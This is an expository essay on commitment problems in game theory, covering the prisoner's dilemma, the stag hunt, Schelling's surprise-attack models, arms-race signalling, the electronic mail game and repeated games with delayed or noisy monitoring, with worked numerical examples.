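# Commitment problems in mutual restraint: why parties defect when they cannot observe their rivals

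## The structure of the problem: temptation, fear and promises that cannot be enforced

A commitment problem is a situation in which several parties cannot reach an outcome they all prefer because none can credibly promise to do its part. It arises wherever restraint, or holding back, puts the party that does it at a disadvantage and benefits the others. Two rival states could both arm less, the members of an oil cartel could all pump less, whaling fleets could all respect a quota, and companies racing to build more powerful AI systems could all slow down. A party defects when it fails to hold back, whether openly or in secret. Economists and political scientists study these cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

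Around 1970, professional ice hockey players skated without helmets, although they knew the danger. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a *Newsweek* report from after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit on the head with a stick. Bobby Hull of Chicago blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and leave them at a disadvantage. One thought it "foolish not to wear a helmet" but went without because the others did. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2005).

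A hockey player who puts on a helmet gives up a small edge to his opponents. If every player wears one, nobody is at a disadvantage and everyone is safer. Players could easily see who wore a helmet, so lack of information was not what stopped them from all doing so. Even television viewers in Boston could see that Don Awrey, who had announced after Green's injury that he would start wearing a helmet, still played without one.

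### Why a party defects even when it can see

Four payoffs describe the simplest version of the problem, in which two parties each decide once whether to hold back or defect. A party receives T (temptation) if it alone defects, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both defect, and S ("sucker") if it alone holds back. Let T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. These numbers follow if restraint lowers a party's own payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3, so that when both hold back, each gains 3 and loses 1, which leaves 2. Each cell below gives the party's own payoff first and its rival's second.

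| | Rival holds back | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party holds back** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Party defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival holds back, the party gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by defecting. If the rival defects, the party gets −1 by holding back and 0 by defecting. Defecting yields 1 more either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The rival has the same payoffs, so both defect, and each gets 0 when they could have had 2.

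Any game with T above R, R above P and P above S is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. In 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners who are each offered leniency for informing on the other.

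In the table, a party that is certain its rival will hold back still defects, because 3 is more than 2, so seeing the rival's restraint would not lead it to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, which makes beliefs about the other player irrelevant. Letting one party move first in full view doesn't help either. The second mover defects whatever it sees, since it gets 3 rather than 2 if the first mover held back and 0 rather than −1 if the first mover defected. The first mover can work this out, so it defects as well. *The role of decentralized punishment*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, notes that even if one party commits itself in advance to hold back, the other will still free-ride. Even a promise that is verified and fully believed can therefore leave the other side's best choice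 unchanged.

Observation starts to matter once parties can act on what they observe. Suppose any party that defects is fined 2. Defecting alone now brings 1, and joint defection brings −2, so restraint is better whatever the rival does (2 against 1, and −1 against −2). Any fine above 1 would work, because without a fine defection gains 1 whatever the rival does. But a fine requires someone with the power to collect it and someone who knows whom to charge. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enforcement depends on at least these two things, and that promises of compliance would be unenforceable where cheating is undetectable, even if punishment were guaranteed.

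In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gains. In an article the following year, he asked "after detection—what?", which Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls the fundamental question of arms-control compliance.

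Defection can have consequences other than a fine. If the second mover can bind itself to answer restraint with restraint and defection with defection, the first mover gets 2 for restraint and 0 for defection, so it holds back. The second mover can keep that promise only if it sees what the first mover has done. When the same parties meet repeatedly, a party that defects today may also face defection from the other tomorrow, possibly without any outside authority being involved.

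### When doubt alone is enough

Now change one number. Let T fall from 3 to 1, so that defecting alone is worth less than joint restraint.

| | Rival holds back | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party holds back** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Party defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A party that is sure its rival will hold back now does the same, because restraint earns it 2 and defection only 1. A party that expects its rival to defect still defects, because defection earns it 0 and restraint −1. Joint restraint and joint defection are both stable, in the sense that neither party gains by switching alone.

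This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The second name comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to relations between states. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, but each may still leave because another hunter might misunderstand the situation, give in to the temptation of a rabbit, or doubt some third hunter. In this game, doubt about the others is by itself a reason to defect, and how much doubt it takes depends on the payoffs.

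A party that sees its rival hold back will now do the same, even without the threat of a penalty. Schelling's hockey paper draws the same distinction across a much larger family of games. Some better outcomes are self-enforcing once people confidently expect them. Others, such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, require coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision or some way of making everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's.

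The payoffs in these tables create two motives for defecting, temptation and fear, which look alike from the outside because both lead to the same action. Temptation is the gain from defecting against a party that holds back (T above R). Fear is the wish to avoid holding back while the other party defects (P above S). Jervis calls these offensive and defensive incentives. The prisoner's dilemma contains both, while the assurance game contains only fear.

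The argument in a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, rests largely on fear. The memorandum considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but if Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building, which biased the whole analysis.

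Whether a remedy works depends on why parties defect. If an outside body compensates any party left holding back alone, raising S from −1 to 0.5, it removes the fear. In the assurance game, restraint then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a party that expects its rival to hold back still prefers to defect, because defecting yields 3 and restraint yields 2.

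One party's temptation can also lead an untempted party to defect. If A has a T of 1 and B has a T of 3, B defects whatever A does, and A defects to protect itself if it knows B's payoffs and expects B to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because the argument for defection depends on what the parties know about each other, which it does not in the ordinary version.

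The hockey players' statements do not show which game they were in. A player who goes without a helmet only because the others do has the preferences of an assurance game, while one who thinks a helmet slows him down would take it off even if everyone else wore one. The league quite possibly had both kinds of player.

### Promises about later conduct

A third motive for defection is distrust of promises about the future. A party that is holding back today, and has every reason to, may still be unable to show that it will hold back next year. Jervis writes that decision makers cannot bind themselves and their successors, because minds change, new leaders come to power and new opportunities arise. In the numbers used above, a rival's T may rise from 1 to 3 after an election or a technical advance, and inspecting its present conduct cannot rule that out.

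In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling gave the extreme example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. Both want the release, and neither is misinformed about what the other has done so far, but the prisoner will have no reason to keep quiet once free.

Hobbes described the elements of the problem in the seventeenth century, long before game theory. In *Leviathan*, he counted gain and safety, along with reputation, among the chief causes of quarrel. He held that whoever performs first under a covenant has no assurance that the other party will perform afterwards, and that covenants "without the sword, are but words". His remedy was a common power over everybody. Schelling looked for other ways to make promises binding, such as hostages or a deal split into small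 steps so that neither side ever risks much. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which he shared with Robert Aumann, treats the work in his 1956 article as his earliest major contribution.

Economists call an arrangement that makes an otherwise empty promise or threat credible a commitment device. The teaching site EconPort's *Commitment Problems and Devices* gives the example of the Mafia's code of silence, where the threat of death for informers changes the prisoners' payoffs so that silence is the better choice. Another example is a corporation's legal right "to be sued". Schelling remarks that nobody wants to be sued, but a company needs that liability before others will lend it money or sign a contract with it.

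All such devices depend on what the parties can find out. Observability is how much they can learn, by any means, about what others have done. Verification is narrower and covers agreed procedures that the parties or an inspector use to check compliance. Some acts, like resigning in protest, are visible by nature, while a person can choose to reveal or conceal a loaded gun. In another example from Schelling's hockey paper, someone who has refrained from fouling a public pond may have no way to prove it, and so cannot earn trust by good conduct. Parties in that position often base the agreement on something they can measure instead. For example, an employer may treat a specified loss of inventory as evidence of theft, though stock can go missing for other reasons.

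### More than two parties

Suppose there are five parties. A party that holds back still loses 1 and produces a benefit of 3, but the other four now share that benefit equally, at 0.75 each. The payoffs in the extreme cases are unchanged: a lone defector gets 3, each party gets 2 if all hold back and 0 if all defect, and a party that holds back alone gets −1.

| How many of the other four hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
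|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from holding back** | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| **Payoff from defecting** | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Defection is better by 1 in every column, so the dilemma remains. The middle of the table is new. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by holding back together than if everybody defected. Here k is 3, because three parties holding back get 0.5 each, while two would get −0.25 each.

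A group of three is fragile, though. The two outsiders get 2.25 each, more than the 2 each would get if both joined, so they have no reason to join, even together. If a member leaves, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the payoffs of the remaining two fall below zero. The group can pressure the outsiders mainly by threatening to disband.

Information alone can help in one kind of many-party case, where the benefit arrives only once enough parties have done their share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a vote in which 13 of 25 supporters must turn out. A supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote does best to vote, because that vote decides the result. A supporter with only a rough idea of the numbers may conclude that one more vote will be either useless or unnecessary, and stay at home. Lakeside residents who must give up fertiliser to keep their lake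 clean face a similar choice. Only small, close-knit groups are likely to have good enough information to avoid this problem.

Mutual restraint is usually harder to sustain when more parties are involved. Where restraint benefits a party only if everyone else also holds back, as in the stag hunt, each party has to trust all the others. If each of the others is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is 90% with one other party, about 66% with four and about 39% with nine.

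Defection also becomes harder to detect and to trace to a particular party. In the two-party game, a rival's defection cuts a compliant party's payoff from 2 to −1. With five parties, one defection cuts it only to 1.25, and with thirty-one only to 1.9, a drop that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to distinguish other states' cooperation from their defection among the factors that affect whether states cooperate. Schelling observes that it usually matters for enforcement whether one can monitor individual choices or only totals. A falling whale population may mean that a fleet has overfished or that the whales have had a bad year, and the fleets cannot tell from the total which of them, if any, is to blame.

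That uncertainty also affects punishment. Between two parties, retaliation hits the party that defected. In a larger group, the easiest way to retaliate is to stop holding back, which hurts everybody. Under one such rule, which FAO describes for parties that meet repeatedly, each party begins by holding back and defects after any round in which at least one other party defected. This rule can sustain universal restraint if the game has no known end and the parties care enough about later rounds. In the five-party example, however, a single breach leads all five to defect within two rounds, and the four that kept the agreement fall from 2 to 0 along with the one that broke it.

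## How doubt about others leads to defection in a single decision

Parties that meet only once cannot retaliate later. If each must also choose before it sees what the others do, it can rely only on its estimate of how likely they are to hold back. That estimate determines the choice in the assurance game (T = 1, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1) but is irrelevant in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much trust restraint requires

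Let p be a party's own estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back earns 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, an average of 3p − 1. Defecting earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of p. Restraint is therefore at least as good when 3p − 1 ≥ p, which means when p is at least 0.5. For any assurance game, the condition is

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

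P − S is the loss from mistakenly holding back against a rival that defects. R − T is the loss from mistakenly defecting against a rival that would have held back. Schelling states the same rule in terms of odds in a footnote: a party should refrain from attacking as long as the odds of being attacked are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

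| Payoffs | P − S | R − T | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| S falls to −4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| T rises to 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| S rises to −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| R rises to 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

In the second row, a party defects against a rival it thinks is 75% likely to comply, even though both like joint restraint best. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it reacted to disturbances that Britain ignored.

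Raising S has the opposite effect. A 1970s proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. Jervis expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay. Without it, anyone who feared a mass exodus wanted to be among the first to leave, since those who left later would get less for their property.

Decisions depend on the payoffs that decision makers believe they face. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, and in the early years it was also willing to give up more for its security. Jervis thinks that the French approach may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. The British approach risked leaving the country with too few arms and trying to conciliate an aggressor. The formula cannot show which country was right, because it takes p as given.

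Doubt has the reverse effect in the game called Chicken, where joint defection is the worst outcome, as in a war that would ruin both sides. A party that expects its rival to defect does better to hold back. With T = 3, R = 2, S = −1 and P = −4, a party should hold back only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 75% or less. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting aggression makes a party more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and less aggressive otherwise.

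### When every party must comply

Suppose that in a larger group, a party that holds back gets 2 if all the others do too and −1 if even one defects. A party that defects gets 1 if all the others hold back and 0 otherwise. The threshold of 0.5 now applies to the chance that all the others hold back. If each holds back with probability q, independently of the rest, then in a group of n parties defecting is better unless qⁿ⁻¹ is at least 0.5.

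| Number of parties | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust needed in each of the others** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

A party that is 90% confident that each of the others will hold back will itself hold back in a group of five but defect in a group of ten. If S is −4, the confidence it needs in each of the others rises to 95% in a group of five and 98% in a group of ten.

Independence is a strong assumption. Fishing fleets, for example, face the same prices and bad winters, so when one has a reason to break its quota, the others probably do too. If the others always act alike, the chance that they all comply is q, and a trust of 0.5 is enough however many there are. An intermediate case is an even chance that a common cause makes the others all act alike, with the others choosing independently if it doesn't. Each party then needs a trust of 0.72 in each of the others if there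 are five parties, and 0.82 if there are ten.

Correlation between the others' choices weakens the case for restraint when only a few of them have to comply. Suppose a party needs at least two of four others to hold back, and each is 60% likely to do so. The chance of getting at least two is 82% if they choose independently but only 60% if they all do the same thing. A party that resembles the others and feels strongly tempted to defect should also expect them to be strongly tempted.

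### How fear feeds on itself

A party estimating whether its rival will defect should also consider that the rival is making its own estimate. In Jervis's account of the stag hunt, a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more afraid that he will defect. That makes them more likely to defect, which gives him more reason to defect himself.

Between states, weapons can have the same effect as words. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany's navy was an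 instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed Germany was to the British navy.

A government that thinks its own arms are obviously defensive will see the other side's alarm as evidence of bad intentions. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. The British in the 1930s were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder where defence has the advantage over attack and where defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

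None of this shows that fear would build up between parties that understand their situation and reason correctly. Schelling (1958) examined whether it could in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

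In Schelling's first model, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if it alone is attacked, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, choosing restraint brings 0.64 on average, provided the other side chooses it too, and attacking brings 0.40, so both refrain. At 80%, restraint brings 0.04 and attacking brings 0.10, so both attack. The tipping point is 50%. War is certain above it, while below it each side's fear that the other will attack out of fear adds nothing to the original risk of an irrational or mistaken attack.

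Schelling had expected a more gradual result, but this one makes sense. If the known risk is large enough to make one party shoot, further layers of suspicion add nothing, and if it is too small, both parties can see that and have nothing else to fear. The same reasoning led him to the odd suggestion that a party may gain by visibly giving up its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compares the parties to two mistrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

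According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), the lack of escalation disappointed Schelling, and he turned to techniques from his training in macroeconomics. He was writing in early 1958, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that if false alarms led both sides to send up bombers, the bombers might meet over the Arctic and each side might take the other's for an attack. In Schelling's second model, each side has a warning system that can either miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more worried sets its system to react on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This makes the other side more worried, and it does the same.

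In this process, the risks can level off or keep rising, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of mistaken attack for every point the other adds. A one-point shock to one side's risk then raises that risk by about 1.33 points in total, which is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5). If each adds more than a full point, the risks keep rising. Each side in this model adjusts only to what it sees, without considering how the other reasons.

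### An arms race that nearly everybody would rather avoid

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that reasoning alone can also lead to escalation. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Arming costs a government c, and each government knows only its own c, so it is unsure of the other's preferences. A government gains μ if only it arms and loses d if only its rival does.

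| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0 | −d |
| **Government arms** | μ − c | −c |

If the rival arms with probability x, the government's expected payoff is −dx from holding back and μ(1 − x) − c from arming. The government therefore arms if its cost c is below μ(1 − x) + dx.

Let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.05 and d = 1.1. A government whose cost is below 0.05 gains from arming whatever its rival does, so 5% of possible governments are committed armers. The other 95% would like it best if nobody armed, but each knows it has a 5% chance of facing a committed armer. That chance is enough to make a government arm if its cost is below 0.05 × 0.95 + 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.1025, so about 10% will arm.

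Both sides can work this out, and the new figure is a reason for still more governments to arm. Because costs are spread evenly, the share that arms equals the cutoff cost, and each round of reasoning turns a share x into

x′ = 0.05 + (d − 0.05)x.

With d = 1.1, the share rises from 5% to 10%, 16% and 22%, and passes 100% after 14 steps of reasoning, before either government has acted. Every government then arms, even one that has a cost of nearly 1 and doesn't want to threaten anyone. On average, each spends 0.5 and gains no advantage.

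In this case, every government arms even when few are committed to arming. If the gain from arming alone is only 0.001, one government in a thousand is committed, and every government still arms, though the reasoning takes 48 steps.

Arming spreads less when the loss from being the only one unarmed is smaller. With d = 0.8, each additional percentage point of expected arming produces only three-quarters of a point more, so the share of governments that arm rises from 5% to 9%, then 12%, and levels off at 20%. This example lies outside Baliga and Sjöström's model, which assumes that d exceeds the highest possible cost of arming. Here, governments with costs above 0.8 would rather be the only one unarmed than pay for weapons.

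Inside the model, the result depends on how costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that universal arming is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of choices from which no party would want to depart alone, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c. They call this the multiplier condition. An even spread satisfies it, and so does any distribution with relatively more governments at the low-cost end. If low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and fear can stop spreading. For example, if F(c) = c² and the other numbers stay at 0.05 and 1.1, then 0.25% of governments are committed and arming can stop at about 0.3%. Everybody arming is also an equilibrium in that case, so restraint is possible but not assured.

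Fear spreads only if governments differ by small degrees, with some nearly committed to arming, others slightly less so, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd that had only two kinds of state, greedy ones and security seekers. In that model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

This result also requires that neither government know the other's cost. Suppose both governments learn one side's cost, and it is above 0.1025, as it will be about 90% of the time. That government can then hold back even if its rival's cost stays private, because only the 5% of rivals who are committed to arming would arm against it, and every other rival can safely hold back too.

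The model proves that rational governments could arm out of fear, so arms races need not come from misunderstanding. It is harder to tell whether any real arms race happened this way, because the result depends on the range of costs one government thought another might have, and nobody can observe that range. The result depends less on the assumption that the governments' costs are independent. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showing that fear can lead to a single outcome either when parties are uncertain enough about each other or when their situations are closely enough correlated.

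### What talk can and cannot achieve

Two governments in this position would presumably try talking. Without an authority to enforce it, even a signed treaty is what economists call cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds nobody. Governments have reason to ignore such messages. Whatever it plans to do, each is better off if its rival stays unarmed, so each would like to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if governments simply divide, with tougher ones sending a hawkish message and milder ones a dovish message, an arms race is certain.

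They did find a more complicated pattern that works, which divides governments into three groups by their cost of arming. "Very tough" governments, with the lowest costs, and "normal" ones, with the highest, both send the dovish message. "Fairly tough" governments, with costs in between, send the hawkish one.

| | Very tough rival (dove) | Fairly tough rival (hawk) | Normal rival (dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
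| **Very tough (dove)** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough one arms |
| **Fairly tough (hawk)** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal (dove)** | Only the rival arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

No group wants to switch messages. A very tough government poses as a dove because most of its rivals are normal and will leave themselves unarmed. A normal government would get into more arms races if it sounded hawkish. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival, and the hawkish message guarantees that it will. It is too willing to arm to risk staying unarmed against a self-declared dove, as normal governments do, but it can safely hold back against another self-declared hawk because very tough governments never send that message.

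In Baliga and Sjöström's model, with μ = 0.05 and d = 1.1, 27% of governments are very tough, 11% are fairly tough and 62% are normal. Neither side arms in 39% of encounters, compared with none when they cannot talk. In another 33%, one side arms against a rival that trusted it. If μ falls to 0.001, neither side arms in 82% of encounters, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share approaches 100% as committed armers become rarer. But the parties can always disregard what they hear, and then everyone arms as before. Another, less successful pattern of messages leads to joint restraint only about half the time.

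A normal government cannot avoid being exploited occasionally, because committed armers have no reason to reveal themselves. Baliga and Sjöström see this kind of deception in the naval agreement of 1935. It limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, and Hitler did not intend to respect it. They classify Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany turned down, as a sincere dovish message. These cases illustrate the three strategies but do not test the model, because classifying them depends on knowing how each one ended.

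Talk is useless in a pure prisoner's dilemma because no news about a rival can change what a party does. Both parties know this about each other, so neither learns anything from the other's promise to hold back. Talk helps in the arms race model because most governments there want to hold back if their rival will, so news about the rival can change their choice. A costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for a party planning to defect, can reveal more about a party's intentions than talk, but neither removes the temptation to defect.

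### When both know, but neither is sure that the other knows

Parties can fail to act together even when they have no doubts about each other's preferences. They may also need common knowledge of the situation, meaning that each knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what happens when parties fall slightly short of common knowledge.

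Two parties can each stay put or make a move. Staying put is usually best, but occasionally circumstances are favourable, and then each party gains M if both move. A party that moves alone loses L, which is larger than M, so moving is worthwhile only if the other is more than 50% likely to move too. Only the first party can see whether circumstances are favourable. If they are, its computer automatically sends the other party's computer a message. The second computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

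A second party that has received nothing stays put, since circumstances are probably unfavourable. If the first party has sent its message and received no confirmation, either the message was lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (a 0.99% chance). The first explanation is slightly more likely (50.25%), and if it is correct, the second party is staying put. So the first party stays put as well.

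The same reasoning applies to the second party. Having sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it must think it slightly more likely than not that its confirmation never arrived, in which case the first party is staying put. This argument holds for any number of messages. After 50 confirmations, both parties know that circumstances are favourable, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still do not move. With common knowledge, moving together would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, because no finite depth of knowledge has the same effect as common knowledge.

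The failure depends largely on how the parties communicate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both sides in the same way. If each notice has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the other, a party that has received one can be 99% sure that its counterpart has too, which may well be enough to justify moving without any confirmation. Coles and Shorrer show in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that larger groups may be able to act together when their messages tend to arrive or fail together. A public announcement works for much the same reason.

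Another objection is that real people do not reason through so many steps. Strzalecki treats the electronic mail game as a prime example of an argument that people fail to follow to its logical conclusion. Rubinstein's analysis was purely theoretical and left open what actual players would do. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge (2020)* reports that people try to coordinate when they have only moderately deep shared knowledge, as though it were common knowledge.

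The same objection applies to the 14 steps in the arms race example. A government that stopped reasoning after three steps would put the chance that its rival would arm at about 22%, and it would hold back if its own cost was above roughly 0.28. Shallow reasoning can therefore protect restraint. It offers less protection when parties can see each other arming and respond, as in Schelling's warning-system model, because each step then requires only a reaction to the last one. People may also skip the calculation. Schelling allowed that they might vaguely sense that a situation is explosive "and respond by exploding".

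## Repeated play when compliance is seen imperfectly or late

The threat that a rival will defect in later rounds can give a party a reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the party cares enough about the future and the rival finds out what it did.

A party's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 if it comes one period later and 1.62 if it comes two periods later. A party may discount because it is impatient or because the relationship may end. Even a perfectly patient party has a δ of 0.9 if each period has a 10% chance of being the last.

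Suppose both parties in the running prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1) see exactly what the other did at the end of each period. Both follow the "grim trigger" rule of holding back until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Holding back forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 3 at once and 0 in every later period. Restraint is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat to defect forever is believable because neither party gains by holding back alone once it expects the other to defect.

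The rule fails if both parties know which period will be the last. They will defect in that period whatever happened before, so threatening to defect then cannot deter defection in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Even without a known end, repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Joint defection in every period is also an equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between. Economists call this result the folk theorem. As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, parties that are patient enough and see each other's acts can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that leave each party better off than the worst the others could impose on it.

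### When detection takes time

Now suppose a defection comes to light only after L periods, where L = 1 is the case above. In the meantime the rival goes on holding back, so a party that has decided to defect will do so throughout and collect 3 in each of the L periods. After that it gets 0. Its total is 3(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ), compared with 2/(1 − δ) for restraint, so restraint holds only if

δᴸ ≥ 1/3.

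| Periods until detection (L) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **δ needed** | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The quantity δᴸ is the weight a party gives today to a payoff L periods away. In this example, a payoff received when the rival responds must be worth at least a third as much to the party as the same payoff today. In general, the minimum fraction is (T − R)/(T − P).

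Compliance depends on how long the lag lasts in real time. A party that discounts the future by 10% a year would comply in the running example even if detection took ten years. This generous limit depends on the response being painful. If joint defection paid 1.8 instead of 0, the fraction would rise to 0.83 and detection would have to come within about 21 months. The formula also holds only if a late response still hurts, which it would not if the defector could use the lag to gain a lasting advantage.

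*Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to parties that see each other's acts perfectly but after fixed delays, which can differ from one pair of parties to another. Random delays add a difficulty, because one party may have learned of a defection while another hasn't. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, solve this by having everyone wait until all the relevant signals have probably arrived. Waiting lengthens the lag, so the parties must be more patient.

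### False alarms

Noise is a separate problem from delay, since a late signal can still be accurate. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) analyzes noisy signals using the same payoffs as the running example. The parties no longer see each other's acts, but at the end of each period they both see one shared signal. The signal is good with probability p if both held back and with a lower probability q if one defected.

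A bad signal has to lead to some punishment, or there would be no reason to hold back. Let D be what the punishment costs each party, measured in today's payoffs. A party that defects gains 1 and makes a bad signal more likely by p − q. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if (p − q)D is at least 1, and the smallest punishment that works is D = 1/(p − q). But even when everybody complies, the signal is bad with probability 1 − p, and the parties then suffer the punishment anyway. On average this costs them (1 − p)D per period, which leaves each with

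2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

No rule that always treats the two parties alike can do better.

The harshest punishment available is to defect forever after the first bad signal. Under that rule, a relationship still in good standing is worth 2/(1 − δp) to each party, so a bad signal costs it δ times that amount. Setting this cost to at least 1/(p − q) gives the condition for any restraint at all:

δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1.

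| Chance of a good signal if both comply (p) | Chance of a good signal if one defects (q) | Best average payoff | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | restraint impossible | – |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.56 |

In the third row, the condition would require δ above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. In the last two rows, a signal that misses 60% of defections but never raises a false alarm allows full restraint, while one that catches every defection but raises a false alarm one time in ten does not. The second signal does, however, work for less patient parties.

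Very patient parties still suffer the loss in the first two rows, even though they can punish less often. Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, and the parties use a shared lottery to decide whether a bad signal ends their cooperation for good. If δ is 0.9, they need to end it after 22% of bad signals, and restraint lasts 45 periods on average. If δ is 0.99, they need to end it after 2% of bad signals, and restraint lasts nearly 500 periods. But parties with a δ of 0.99 also give far more weight to payoffs after the breakdown. The two effects cancel exactly, so the average payoff is 1.67 in both cases.

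Punishments of limited length give the same figure. Very patient parties could respond to every bad signal with two periods of joint defection and then return to restraint. They would average ten periods of restraint for every two of punishment, for an average payoff of 20/12, or 1.67, per period. When p is 0.8, each punishment must last five periods, and restraint then lasts only five periods on average before the next bad signal. The parties therefore spend half their time punishing each other, even though neither has defected from the agreement.

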